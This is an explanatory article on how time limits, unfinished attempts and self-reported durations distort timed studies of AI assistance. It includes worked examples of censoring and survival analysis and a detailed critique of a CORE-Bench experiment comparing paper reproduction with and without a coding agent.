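# How time limits, unfinished tasks and self-reported times affect studies of AI assistance

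## What a timed comparison measures and how it can go wrong

A timed comparison is an experiment that measures how long people take to do the same kind of work with and without a tool. Researchers have long used it to judge software interfaces, and now also use it to measure the value of AI assistants, programs built on large language models that write code, answer questions or carry out whole tasks on instruction. When it tests an AI assistant, a timed comparison is one kind of uplift study, an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do or how fast they do it.

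The result of a timed comparison is usually a single number, the percentage by which people worked faster with the tool. That number depends partly on the tool, but also on when the researchers stop the clock, what they do with people who have not finished by then, and whether the times come from a computer log or from participants' memory. These choices can make a tool that saves no time seem to cut the time almost in half.

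### The basic experiment

A trial at Google clearly illustrates the parts of a timed comparison. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, recruited 96 of the company's software engineers and randomly assigned 48 to switch on three AI features in their code editor and 48 to switch them off. All of them had the same task, building a service that logs messages from a made-up product, starting from ten files and 474 lines of existing code. The task was finished when all the automated tests passed. The researchers used a computer log to measure time from when an engineer created a workspace for the study until the last interaction with the editor, counting work in the editor and in related tools such as code search.

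A fair comparison depends mainly on random assignment, which keeps programmers' speed and enthusiasm for AI from influencing which arm they join. Some programmers are far quicker than others (times in this trial ran from 4.4 to 271.1 minutes), and if people chose their own arm, the keen users of AI might also happen to be the quick ones.

Researchers can also randomise tasks instead of people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did so at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Each of 16 programmers listed pieces of work they wanted to do anyway, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each one. If the programmers had made their lists after the flip, they could have cut the AI-assisted work into smaller pieces, making each piece look quick. Because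 everybody works in both arms, differences in personal speed largely cancel out. The drawback is that people know which task belongs to which arm while they are still deciding what to finish.

How a study defines finishing can matter as much as whether it assigns people at random. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed 153 novices through laboratory tasks, 77 with access to language models and 76 with only the internet. Access to the models did not consistently raise the share of people who completed a whole task within the study period. Yet the group with access had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Researchers who timed an intermediate step would have reported a clear benefit, much larger than if they had waited for the end product.

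### Time ratio and percentage saving

The time ratio is the unassisted time divided by the assisted time:

R = unassisted time / assisted time

A ratio of 2 means that the assisted work took half as long, 1 means no difference, and anything below 1 means that the tool slowed people down. Many studies give a percentage saving instead, the share of the unassisted time that disappears. The two convert as follows:

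saving = 1 − 1/R  and  R = 1/(1 − saving)

A time ratio (unassisted time divided by assisted time) of 1.25 is a saving of 20%, a ratio of 2 is 50%, and a ratio of 4 is 75%. As savings grow, each further percentage point raises the ratio by more, and going from a 50% to a 75% saving doubles it. Becker and colleagues use a third measure, the assisted time divided by the unassisted time, minus 1, which makes savings negative. Their main result, +19%, is therefore a slowdown, equal to a time ratio of 1/1.19, or 0.84.

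"Faster" can mean less time per task or more tasks per hour, and the two give different percentages. In the Google trial, the raw averages were 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, which is 16% less time or 19% more tasks per hour. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and habits of AI use, Paradis and colleagues put the effect at 21% and describe the developers as about 21% faster. That figure is the reduction in time, which is equivalent to 27% more tasks per hour.

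### Why analysts take logarithms

Task times are skewed because they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. In *About Time*, a guide for people who test software interfaces, Rummel compares the pattern to radioactive decay. If everyone still working always has the same chance of finishing in the next minute, about 6% will still be working after four times the median time. Real data often have an even longer tail of slow times.

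With a tail like that, one slow person can shift the average of a small group by more than the tool does. Taking the logarithm of each time reduces the influence of very long times. It also turns a proportional saving into a constant difference, so a tool that halves every time subtracts 0.69 from every natural logarithm. The analyst compares the average logarithms and converts the difference back to a percentage. In the preferred regression of Paradis and colleagues, the coefficient for AI was β = −0.24, which gives a saving of (1 − exp(−0.24)) × 100 = 21%. That estimate is quite uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for β ran from −0.51 to 0.03, or from a 40% saving to a 3% increase in time.

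Converting an average of logarithms back to time gives a geometric mean, which gives long times less weight than the ordinary mean does. Becker and colleagues explain that exp(β) still equals the ratio of ordinary means when the random scatter around the model is independent of the arm. A tool that makes most attempts quick but a few very slow breaks this condition. Gamma regression, a model for positive, skewed quantities, avoids the problem when the analyst uses it to model the logarithm of the mean rather than the mean of the logarithms. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of a chatbot with a graphical dashboard for industrial tasks, uses this method and reports its effects as time ratios. For example, one task took 3.58 times as long as another.

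### When the clock stops before the work does

Because researchers cannot wait indefinitely, many set a time limit that ends an attempt whether or not the work is done. An attempt cut off by the limit has a right-censored time, meaning the researcher knows only that the duration is longer than the limit. In the notation of *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wang, Li and Reddy, 2017), the researcher observes min(T, C), the smaller of the true time T and the censoring time C, along with a marker for which of the two it was.

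A researcher can handle an attempt that is unfinished at the time limit in three ways. They can drop it and average only the finishers, meaning the attempts that reached the required result. They can record its time as the limit, as if the person had finished at that moment. Or they can record its time as "longer than the limit" and use a statistical method that can handle such entries.

Suppose a study has two equally matched arms of five people, one with the tool and one without. The people without the tool need 60, 90, 120, 180 and 300 minutes, a mean of 150. The tool halves every time, to 30, 45, 60, 90 and 150 minutes, a mean of 75. The true ratio of time without the tool to time with it is 2.0.

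If the study stops everyone at 160 minutes, all five assisted people finish but two of the unassisted people do not. Recording those two at the limit gives unassisted times of 60, 90, 120, 160 and 160, a mean of 118, and the ratio of means falls to 118/75 = 1.57. Dropping them leaves 60, 90 and 120, a mean of 90, so the ratio falls to 90/75 = 1.2 and the measured time saving falls from 50% to 17%. This happens because the two slowest assisted people still count towards their group's average, while the two slowest unassisted people do not. If the two unfinished times are recorded at the limit, the medians remain 120 and 60 minutes, so their ratio stays at 2.0.

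The error can also go the other way and exaggerate the saving. Suppose the tool helps most people but greatly slows others, so that assisted times are 30, 45, 60, 200 and 400 minutes. Unassisted times are as before, and the limit is 350 minutes. The assisted mean is 147 minutes and the true ratio is 150/147 = 1.02, which is almost no saving. Only the 400-minute attempt goes unfinished. Excluding it lowers the assisted mean to 83.75 minutes and raises the ratio to 1.79, an apparent saving of 44%.

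| Calculation | First example (limit 160) | Second example (limit 350) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means, no limit | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| Ratio of geometric means, no limit | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| Unfinished attempts recorded at the limit | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| Finishers only | 1.20 | 1.79 |
| Ratio of medians | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In both examples, dropping unfinished attempts makes the arm that loses more of them look faster than it was. Random assignment made the two arms comparable at the start, but the tool affects who finishes, so the finishers in the two arms are no longer comparable. Recording unfinished attempts as taking the full time limit biases these comparisons in the same direction, but by less.

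The bottom row also needs careful reading. In the second example, the typical person finishes in half the time, and the ratio of 2.0 describes that correctly. But an employer who pays for all the hours, including the 400-minute case, saves almost nothing. The employer's saving depends on the mean, and when a tool widens the spread of times, the change in the mean can be very different from the change in the median.

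Piedade, Dias and Correia (2022) ran into the first problem in *Visual Notations in Container Orchestrations*, which compared a graphical tool for configuring software (no AI involved) with the usual text files. About half of the group without the tool ran out of time on two of the tasks. The researchers recorded the time limit as these participants' time, and say the differences might have been sharper without a limit.

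How much dropping unfinished attempts distorts a comparison depends on how many are dropped and from which arm. In the Google trial, 93 of 96 engineers finished, and the averages cover 47 and 46 people, presumably the finishers. Adding the other three at 271 minutes, the longest time recorded, would only move the raw ratio from 1.19 to 1.21. *SkillLens* (2026) reports a smaller trial of an AI tool for finding and fixing faults in the skills of AI agents. Nine of ten participants finished in each arm, and the median time among finishers was 26 minutes with the tool and 32 minutes with the baseline. The equal completion rates are somewhat reassuring, but the missing person might have needed 45 minutes in one arm and 200 in the other. Including them would hardly change the medians, since one more slow person moves each median by half a place in the ranking, but it could change the means of 24.7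 and 32.2 minutes more. The paper cautions that its comparison leaves out the incomplete tasks and does not establish a statistically significant difference.

### Methods that keep the unfinished attempts

Task times known only to be "longer than the limit" can be handled with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. For task times, the event is finishing the task, and "surviving" means still working on it.

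The Kaplan-Meier curve gives the estimated share of attempts still unfinished at each moment. It starts at 1 and steps down whenever somebody finishes. At each step the analyst multiplies the current height by (r − d)/r, where r is the number of people still working just before that moment and d is the number who finish at it. Somebody whose attempt ends for another reason is no longer counted in r, but the curve does not step down. For the unassisted arm of the first example, the curve drops to 0.8 at 60 minutes, 0.6 at 90 and 0.4 at 120, and stays there because nobody else finishes before the limit. If every attempt finishes, the curve is the observed share still unfinished at each moment. *Too much information* (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) uses this estimator for a program that solves logic problems, because waiting for every run to end was not feasible. The biology trial plots its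 completions the same way, but as a rising curve that shows the share finished.

The method assumes no particular shape for the distribution of times. The median is the time at which the curve reaches one half, here 120 minutes, and the time limit does not affect it as long as at least half of the attempts in each arm finish. With a limit of 100 minutes, only two of the five unassisted people would have finished, and the researcher would know only that the median is above 100 minutes.

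Restricted mean time is the average time spent up to a stated limit, with unfinished attempts counting as lasting until the limit. *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* defines it as the expected value of min(T, τ), where τ is the limit, and this equals the area under the survival curve from 0 to τ. For the unassisted arm the area is

60 × 1 + 30 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 118 minutes,

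the same 118 as before. Recording unfinished attempts at the limit is therefore a sound calculation, provided that the researcher presents the result as time spent within the first 160 minutes and does not pass it off as the time that the work takes. Within those 160 minutes the tool saves 43 minutes per person. Often nothing better is available without further assumptions. *Estimation of Heterogeneous Restricted Mean Survival Time Using Random Forest* makes the point that censoring can leave the ordinary mean impossible to estimate, because the data may contain no information about what happens beyond the limit.

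The weakness of the restricted mean is that it depends on the time limit. In the first example, with the same people and the same tool, the ratio of restricted means is 1.38 for a limit of 100 minutes, 1.57 for 160 and 2.0 for 300. Two studies can therefore get different results only because their time limits differ.

The Cox model uses the hazard, which here means the rate at which people who are still working finish. It lets that rate vary over time in any way, but assumes that the tool always multiplies it by the same factor, the hazard ratio. This ratio measures how much likelier an assisted person is to finish in the next minute, given that they haven't yet, and does not directly measure how much time they save. If the finishing rate is constant, a hazard ratio of 2 means that assisted people take half the time. If the rate grows in proportion to the time already spent, halving all completion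 times gives a hazard ratio of 4.

Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, fitted the model to one researcher's attempts to re-implement published machine learning papers, and found a factor of 4.46 for papers with excellent readability. Raff interprets this as a 4.46-fold reduction in time, which is correct only in the constant-rate case. Raff treats each failed attempt as a right-censored time, meaning that the researcher might still have succeeded with more effort. Nobody had recorded how long the failed attempts lasted, so Raff assigned each one the average time of the successful attempts, 218.8 days, and found qualitatively similar results with the median, 53.5 days.

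The hazard ratio cannot be constant in the second example. After one hour, two assisted and four unassisted people are still working. After three hours, two assisted people and one unassisted person are still working, so the curves have crossed. *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials* describes the same problem in a lung cancer trial whose curves were intertwined for the first four months. The reported hazard ratio was 0.75, which looks like a substantial benefit, but the median times to progression or death in the two groups were 4.3 and 4.5 months. One reason to prefer the restricted mean, according to *Modeling the Restricted Mean Survival Time Using Pseudo‐Value Random Forests*, is that it still allows a meaningful comparison when the hazards are not proportional.

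Censored log-normal regression estimates the time ratio directly. It assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, and that the tool shifts this curve without changing its width. This means the tool multiplies every time by the same factor. *Survival Analysis Part II* calls models that make this assumption accelerated failure time models. *Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (2020) explains that a finished attempt contributes the probability density at its exact time, while an unfinished one contributes the probability of lasting beyond the limit. The estimated factor is the one that makes all these observations together most probable.

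This regression gives a time ratio of about 2.0 when fitted to the first example with two of the ten times cut off. This is correct because the regression's assumption holds in that example. In the second example, the tool halves three of the times and lengthens the other two, so no single factor can describe its effect. The regression gives about 1.3 there, which is close to the ratio of geometric means (1.40) and far from the ratio of ordinary means (1.02).

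### Giving up is different from running out of time

Survival methods also assume that censoring is noninformative. According to *Survival Analysis Part I*, people who drop out of observation at some point should be "as likely to have a subsequent event" as those who remain. A time limit fixed in advance meets this assumption because it is 160 minutes for everyone, however well the work is going. Someone who gives up after 100 minutes has probably done so because the work was going badly, which would violate the assumption.

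Suppose the unassisted person who would have needed 180 minutes gives up at 100. Treating this as a chance interruption assumes that the person would have finished at the same rate as the two who carried on. The Kaplan-Meier curve then falls to 0.3 at 120 minutes instead of 0.4, and the restricted mean drops from 118 minutes to 114. Entering 100 minutes as a finishing time would be worse, because it counts quitting as finishing quickly and lowers the average to 106.

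Rummel proposes ranking participants in usability tests after the slowest successful one if they gave up, hit the time limit or handed in a wrong solution, on the assumption that they would have taken very long to succeed. But someone interrupted by a phone call or a system crash might have finished a minute later, so Rummel ranks them by their time at the interruption and applies the standard correction.

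When the reasons for stopping are less clear, analysts can weight the participants who remain. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* recommends first identifying characteristics that predict who drops out, then estimating each person's probability of remaining under observation. People who stay when others like them tended to leave receive more weight. If half of the novices in an arm quit, each remaining novice counts roughly double. The method can only correct for characteristics that researchers recorded, which usually don't include how discouraged a participant privately felt.

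A tool can also change how readily people quit. An assistant that always offers another suggestion might keep someone working on a hopeless task for an hour after an unassisted person would have given up. The two arms would then have different kinds of unfinished attempts, and applying the same rule to both may bias the comparison.

### When participants keep the time

So far the clock has been accurate. Some studies rely on self-reported durations, the participants' own statements of how long a piece of work took, and people misjudge time. Suppose that they report a fraction k of the true time. The ratio that the study finds is then

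reported R = true R × k(unassisted) / k(assisted)

If people report the same fraction k of their true time in both arms, k cancels out of the time ratio. If everyone under-reports by 30%, for example, the ratio is still correct, although the saving in minutes is 30% too small. If k differs between the arms, it biases the ratio. When people report 95% of their unassisted time and 85% of their assisted time, the ratio of unassisted to assisted time is inflated by a factor of 0.95/0.85 = 1.12, and a tool with no effect appears to save about 11% of the time.

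There is reason to expect k, the ratio of reported to actual time, to differ between assisted and unassisted work. *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* cites an experiment in which people overestimated intervals shorter than 15 minutes and underestimated those between 15 and 90 minutes. A tool that cuts a 40-minute job to 10 minutes moves the work from the underestimated range to the overestimated one. If k were 0.9 for the long job and 1.1 for the short one, a true ratio of 4 would appear as 3.3. Mental effort may also matter. In *The effect of attention and working memory*, people judged intervals of 30 to 90 seconds while doing a memory task, and they underestimated more as the task got harder. If the same pattern holds when an assistant takes over the hard thinking, people working without it would under-report their time more, and the study would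 understate the benefit.

That evidence is shaky, though. *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* reports a failed attempt to reproduce an established finding about mental load and duration estimates. These experiments also timed intervals of seconds, and it is unclear how much they tell us about an afternoon of programming. The evidence on advance warning is stronger. In *An Ecological Approach to Prospective and Retrospective Timing of Long Durations*, a study of people playing video games, estimates averaged 23% higher when players knew beforehand that they would be asked for one. A researcher who warns only one arm could introduce an error of that size into the ratio.

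The best way to check self-reported times is to time the same tasks independently. Becker and colleagues did this with screen recordings, and found a slowdown of 24% from the self-reports and 25% from the recordings. If the recordings are right, k(unassisted)/k(assisted) was about 1.01 for those tasks, where k is reported time divided by actual time. This is reassuring for that group of programmers, who knew that they had to report their time and were usually recording their screens.

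The formula does not apply to people's estimates of how much time the tool saved them. Those estimates depend on how long the same work would have taken without the tool. Nobody experienced that duration, so there is no true time that a person's report could be a fraction of.

### Elapsed, active and waiting time

Two accurate measurements of how long a task took can differ because one records elapsed time and the other records active time. Elapsed time runs from the start of the work to its end. Active time is the part of it in which the person worked on the task. Before AI tools, the difference consisted of lunch, meetings and other work. AI tools add the time a person spends waiting for the tool to carry out an instruction.

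In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled by hand, programmers using the tools of early 2025 spent only about 4% of their time on AI-allowed tasks waiting for output, though one mentioned using Twitter during the longer waits. Agents, which work through many steps without supervision, widen the gap between how long a task takes and how long the user works on it. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compares a copilot, which makes suggestions while the user types, with an agent that does the coding itself. It measures effort with the copilot as the whole time from start to end, but with the agent it counts only the time the user spends reading the output and writing the next instruction, not the time the agent runs.

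Active time is a reasonable measure of effort, but using it instead of elapsed time can reverse a conclusion about speed. Suppose a job takes 40 minutes by hand. With an agent, the person spends 5 minutes writing instructions, the agent runs for 30, and the person spends 10 minutes checking the result. The speedup is 40/15 = 2.7 in active time but 40/45 = 0.9, a slight slowdown, in elapsed time. Active time is more relevant if the person does other work while the agent runs, and elapsed time is more relevant if they sit and watch or if a customer is waiting.

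Over long periods, elapsed time can become unrelated to the time spent working. Raff's reproduction times are the days between a start date and an end date, some of them years apart, and the work in between was not continuous. A job, a shortage of computing resources or a second project could all lengthen the recorded time without adding any work.

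## Reproducing research papers with a coding agent under a three-hour limit

*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a paper from June 2026, includes a small randomised experiment in which people tried to reproduce published research results with and without a coding agent. The three-hour limit cut off a fifth of the unassisted attempts and none of the assisted ones, so it lowered the measured times only for unassisted attempts.

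The paper is mainly about CORE-Bench, a set of tasks that test whether an AI agent can rerun scientific code and obtain the published result. The best agents now complete nearly all of these tasks, but that doesn't show whether an agent saves time for a person doing the same kind of work. The work involves downloading the code and data that a paper's authors released, getting the code to run, and checking whether it produces a particular number from the paper. Getting the code to run can take a long time because old programs often depend on versions of other software that no longer install easily.

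### Fifty attempts on twenty papers

Five of the paper's co-authors, called evaluators in the paper, did the reproductions. All five have a master's degree in data science and experience with this kind of task. They worked on ten machine learning papers that had won awards at major conferences since 2011 and ten social science papers from a collection kept by the Institute for Replication, which rechecks published studies. Each paper had one target, such as the number of dialogues in a training set (8,438) or a single regression coefficient (−0.057).

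In the assisted arm, evaluators used Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, running the model GPT-5.4 at its extra-high reasoning setting. The agent received the paper, a link to the code, the target and a standard instruction. It could write and run commands without asking permission each time, but had to stop and consult the evaluator after two or three failed attempts at the same error. In the unassisted arm, evaluators could use documentation, forums and ordinary web search, but no generative AI. They added "-ai" to every Google query to suppress the automatic summaries. Both arms had a limit of three hours per attempt.

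A second attempt at the same paper benefits from the first, so each paper's assisted and unassisted attempts had to come from different people, and the quicker person might happen to get the agent. The researchers reduced this risk by blocking, meaning they randomised only among assignments that met certain balance rules. Every evaluator took ten papers, five in each arm, and every paper went to two or three evaluators, with at least one attempt in each arm. To total 50 attempts, ten papers must have had two attempts and ten must have had three. Of those with three, five had an extra assisted attempt and five had an extra unassisted one.

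Evaluators also worked through their papers in random order, so that practice would not favour either arm. Nobody attempted a paper they had come across while helping to select the 20.

### From durations to a time ratio

The researchers fitted a linear regression to the natural logarithm of each duration:

log(duration) = α + β × unassisted + paper term + evaluator term + error

Here "unassisted" is 1 for an attempt without the agent and 0 for an attempt with it. The paper and evaluator terms are fixed effects, so each of the 20 papers and each of the five evaluators gets a separate constant. Suppose one evaluator needs 120 minutes for a paper without the agent and another needs 60 minutes with it. Some of that difference could be because the second evaluator is faster in general. Their other attempts, half of them in each arm, show how their speeds compare, and the evaluator terms adjust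 for this. The paper terms adjust for difficulty in the same way, so a hard paper does not make the arm with the extra attempt at it look slower.

The estimate of β was 0.7485, so unassisted attempts lasted exp(0.7485) = 2.11 times as long as assisted ones. Assisted attempts therefore took 53% less time.

The standard error of 0.092 allows for the possibility that one person's ten attempts resemble each other, as they could if, for example, that person is unusually good at directing the agent. The usual formula for such clustered errors is valid only in large samples, and this study had only five people. The researchers therefore used a corrected version called CR2 and estimated the degrees of freedom as 3.7, which gave a p-value of 0.00176. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) recommends using both adjustments together, and reports that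 the degrees of freedom matter more in its examples. These figures give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.8 for the time ratio, so the direction of the effect is clear for these five people, but its size is imprecise.

### The five attempts that reached the limit

Five of the 25 unassisted attempts reached the 180-minute limit, and the regression uses 180 minutes as their duration. The researchers acknowledge that these times are right-censored and that the model does not account for this. They call the estimate conservative in this respect because only unassisted attempts hit the limit. The abstract listed by ICML, a machine learning conference, gives a speedup of "about a factor of two" and doesn't mention the limit.

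They are right about the direction, since any longer time for those five attempts would raise the unassisted average. A simple calculation shows by how much. In a perfectly balanced design, β is the difference between the average log durations in the two arms. The five attempts make up a fifth of the unassisted arm, so if each had needed T minutes, β would rise by

(5/25) × ln(T/180)

If all five had needed 360 minutes, this would be 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139. The coefficient would then be 0.887 and the time ratio about 2.4.

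| Assumed time for each of the five attempts | Added to the coefficient | Time ratio | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 minutes (as analysed) | 0 | 2.11 | 53% |
| 240 minutes | 0.058 | 2.24 | 55% |
| 360 minutes | 0.139 | 2.43 | 59% |
| 540 minutes | 0.220 | 2.63 | 62% |
| 720 minutes | 0.277 | 2.79 | 64% |
| 33 hours | 0.480 | 3.41 | 71% |

These are illustrations, not re-estimates, because nobody knows how long the five attempts would have taken. The last row is extreme but has a precedent. *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science* (2025) uses as its benchmark a study that took one researcher 33 hours to reproduce by hand and two users of an AI system about an hour each.

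The ratio rises slowly because taking logarithms reduces the influence of long times. Each of the five attempts would have had to last about 11 hours to push the ratio past the upper end of the confidence interval, and about 17 hours to bring it to 3. For moderate overruns, the time limit therefore matters less than the small number of evaluators.

The limit affects the ratio of ordinary means much more than the ratio in the table, and the ratio of ordinary means is what matters to someone paying for the hours. The recorded times of the five attempts total 15 hours, and those of the other 20 unassisted attempts total less than 60. If the five had taken 33 hours each, they would total 165 hours. The mean unassisted time and the ratio of ordinary means would then at least triple, while the ratio in the table would rise only from 2.1 to 3.4.

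The actual design is not perfectly balanced, so the attempts are not all weighted equally. An unassisted attempt counts about twice as much on a paper with one unassisted and two assisted attempts as on a paper with two unassisted and one assisted. Ignoring the evaluator terms, the combined weight of the five capped attempts could be from 0.14 to 0.29 instead of 0.20, depending on which papers they belong to. If each capped attempt is counted as 360 minutes, the time ratio would be between about 2.3 and 2.6.

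### Dropping the five attempts or modelling them

Leaving out the capped attempts would probably have lowered the ratio. In the simple calculation, leaving them out changes β by 0.2 × ln(g/180), where g is the geometric mean of the other 20 unassisted times in minutes. The ratio would fall to 1.84 if g were 90 minutes and to 1.70 if g were 60 minutes.

If the regression includes paper terms, dropping capped attempts could either raise or lower the estimated ratio. When a paper had only two attempts and the analyst drops the unassisted one, the assisted one has no comparison, so the paper no longer affects the estimate. Suppose all five capped attempts came from such papers. If the assisted attempts on those papers took 45 minutes each, the papers' recorded ratio is 4, and removing them would lower the overall ratio to about 1.8. If the assisted attempts took 150 minutes each, the recorded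 ratio is only 1.2, and removing the papers would raise the overall ratio to about 2.5. The second case could occur with papers that are slow for everyone, for instance because the code takes a long time to run.

A censored regression would estimate the missing time instead of assuming it. It needs the 50 durations, a marker for the capped ones, the paper and evaluator for each attempt, and an assumption about how the durations scatter around the model's predictions, usually that their logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If an attempt with a predicted duration of exactly 180 minutes is still unfinished at that point, the logarithm of its final duration will be on average 0.8σ above ln 180. With a σ of 0.5, that corresponds to about 270 minutes, and five such attempts would bring the ratio to roughly 2.3. With a σ of 1, the figures are about 400 minutes and a ratio of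 2.5.

The answer therefore depends on σ, which is hard to estimate from so little data. The regression has 25 coefficients (the intercept, the effect of the agent, 19 for the papers and four for the evaluators) and only 50 durations. Standard maximum likelihood does not correct for the number of coefficients, so it would understate σ by a factor of about 1.4 even without censoring. One way around this is to treat the paper terms as draws from a common distribution, which leaves fewer free parameters.

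The model would also have to stay simple. *Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021) gives an artificial example where the standard fit of a censored regression fails, producing a large coefficient with an even larger standard error. Something similar would happen here if an analyst estimated a separate effect of the agent for a paper whose only unassisted attempt was stopped at the time limit, because the data would put no upper bound on that effect. Estimating one effect for all papers avoids the problem, since 20 unassisted attempts ended before the limit.

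How much an analyst gains from this depends on the share of times that are censored. In simulations, *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood* (2022) found that ordinary least squares fell further behind as the censored share grew to one half. In the CORE-Bench experiment, 10% of times are censored overall, but all the censored times are in one arm.

### Timestamps corrected by hand

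A script recorded the first and last timestamp of every session. Evaluators took the difference, subtracted lunch breaks and other time away from the keyboard, added any analysis they did after the last timestamp, and entered the total in a questionnaire. The durations therefore combine computer-recorded times with self-reported corrections. The three-hour limit applied to the corrected duration, so the corrections could determine whether an attempt counted as reaching the limit. For example, a 210-minute session with a 40-minute lunch break would be within the limit.

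Some correction is necessary, because otherwise breaks such as lunch would count as working time. But the evaluators knew which arm they were in, and as co-authors they had an interest in the result. The researchers mention that there may have been demand effects, meaning that participants behave in the way they think the study expects. This could affect the recorded times even if nobody cheated, for example if an evaluator deducted interruptions more carefully from some sessions than from others.

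Time away from the keyboard is particularly ambiguous with an agent, because the agent can keep working while the evaluator is away. The instructions told evaluators to subtract time away from the keyboard, with no exception for time when the agent was working. Suppose an assisted session lasts 75 minutes, and the evaluator spends 15 of them getting coffee while the agent installs software. Those 15 minutes belong in the elapsed time because the work continued, but an evaluator who followed the instructions literally would record 60 minutes. Compared with an unassisted time of 127 minutes, the time ratio would then be 2.1 instead of 1.7. The same can happen in the unassisted arm while a long program runs, but less often if evaluators spend most of their unassisted time reading and fixing code.

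Reporting errors can change the ratio even when they are the same in both arms. If evaluators always forget to count the last ten minutes of analysis, they report true times of 127 and 60 minutes as 117 and 50. The ratio then rises from 2.1 to 2.3, because ten minutes is a larger share of the shorter session.

Only very large errors could produce the whole effect, however. If the agent saved no time, evaluators would have had to remove 53% of the assisted time and none of the unassisted time to get a ratio of 2.11. More realistically, the corrections may move the ratio by a few tenths, about as much as the time limit probably does.

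The researchers published terminal logs from both arms, so anyone could rerun the regression on the raw differences between timestamps. If the ratio stays near 2.1, the corrections don't matter much. Readers could also compare the minutes each evaluator subtracted with the gaps in the log, and check whether the agent or a program was running during those gaps. But a terminal log doesn't record someone reading the paper or searching a forum in a browser, so a half hour without log entries in an unassisted session could be a lunch break or work. The logs also can't confirm time added after the last timestamp, or show whether an evaluator who expected the agent to do better tried less hard when working alone.

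### An attempt that ended did not always succeed

The duration measures how long an attempt lasted, whether or not it produced the target. In the assisted arm, 15 attempts matched the published value exactly, three came within a tolerance interval, and seven failed. In the unassisted arm, 11 matched exactly, four came within the interval, and ten failed. Five of the ten unassisted failures counted as failures only because they exceeded the limit. The other five, and all seven assisted failures, ended in time without a match, and the regression treats these 12 attempts as complete.

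Treating the recorded duration as a completion time is reasonable for some of the failed attempts. Nobody obtained a matching value on two of the 20 papers, which accounts for at least two failures in each arm. An evaluator who establishes that the released code doesn't give the published number has finished useful work. In other cases, the evaluator or the agent may have made a mistake that more time would have corrected. If the goal is a matching result, those durations are too short, and the assisted arm has slightly more of them.

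The simple calculation shows roughly how much this matters. If each of the 12 attempts had needed twice as long to reach a match, β would change by (5 − 7)/25 × ln 2 = −0.055, and the time ratio would fall to 2.0. If the five capped attempts had also needed twice their recorded time, the ratio would be 2.3. The time limit therefore makes the estimate conservative, but the failures may make it too high.

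The rule for deciding whether a result matched the paper also affected how long the work took. If the first result did not match, evaluators had to run the code twice more and check whether the published value fell within the range that the three results implied. A near miss could therefore take much longer than an immediate match. In one assisted session, the agent ran the two repeats in parallel, so they took about as long as one.

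### Elapsed time and human effort

The agent completed 19 of the 25 assisted attempts without help, except that the evaluator started the computing environment and the agent, as the study design required. In three of the other six, evaluators gave only minor suggestions or answers. In one, the agent made major errors and the evaluator had to redirect it, and in another the evaluator first had to clarify the scope of the task. In the last, the agent spent a long time on a wrong approach before it stopped and proposed one that worked. Asking for guidance could save a lot of time. In one session, the agent paused and estimated that training all 40 models for a paper would take over ten days, so it and the evaluator switched to already trained models.

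The ratio of 2.11 compares elapsed time, excluding breaks, so it includes minutes when the agent was working and the evaluator was idle. The experiment did not measure how long evaluators were actively working, and the saving in human effort could be much larger. Suppose an unassisted attempt takes 127 minutes and an assisted one takes 60, of which the evaluator spends 15 starting the session and checking the result. The ratio of elapsed times is 2.1. The ratio of active times is 8.5 if the evaluator was busy for all 127 minutes of the unassisted attempt, or 6.5 if 30 of those minutes were spent waiting for code to run.

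Studies of effort can report larger savings for this reason alone. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (Thareja, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a coding agent reduced the effort of reproducing experiments in networking, molecular dynamics and genomics by roughly 4 to 6 times. The agent wrote and ran the code, while a researcher reviewed it and gave guidance. The same agent could produce a ratio of 5 in that study and 2.11 in the CORE-Bench experiment.

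Neither measure includes what an evaluator learns about the code by working through it by hand. The CORE-Bench researchers list this as a benefit of manual reproduction that their experiment misses. An evaluator who let the agent do everything may still have to spend time learning how the code works before building on it.

### Papers chosen for short computations

The researchers selected only papers whose code they expected to run in less than 45 minutes in total. Computing time is usually about the same with and without the agent, so adding more of it makes any saving a smaller share of the total time. Suppose getting the code to work takes 100 minutes without the agent and 35 with it. If computing adds 20 minutes, the time ratio is 120/55 = 2.2. If it adds four hours, the ratio is 340/275 = 1.2. A three-hour limit would then hide the saving completely, because both attempts would stop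 at 180 minutes and the ratio would be 1.

The ratio of elapsed times is therefore probably closer to 1 for papers with long computations than for those in this sample, even if the agent saves the person just as much work. The 45-minute limit applied to a forecast that excluded the time for installing software, downloading data and the agent's reasoning. At least one assisted attempt exceeded the limit.

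Other selection rules could have had the opposite effect. The researchers accepted only papers with code in Python or R and data that anyone could download without registering. Award-winning papers may also have better documentation than most. These rules exclude some papers that could keep a person stuck for days, where an agent that can repair old software might save the most time. They would also exclude papers on which the agent would have made no progress, so their effect on the average is unclear.

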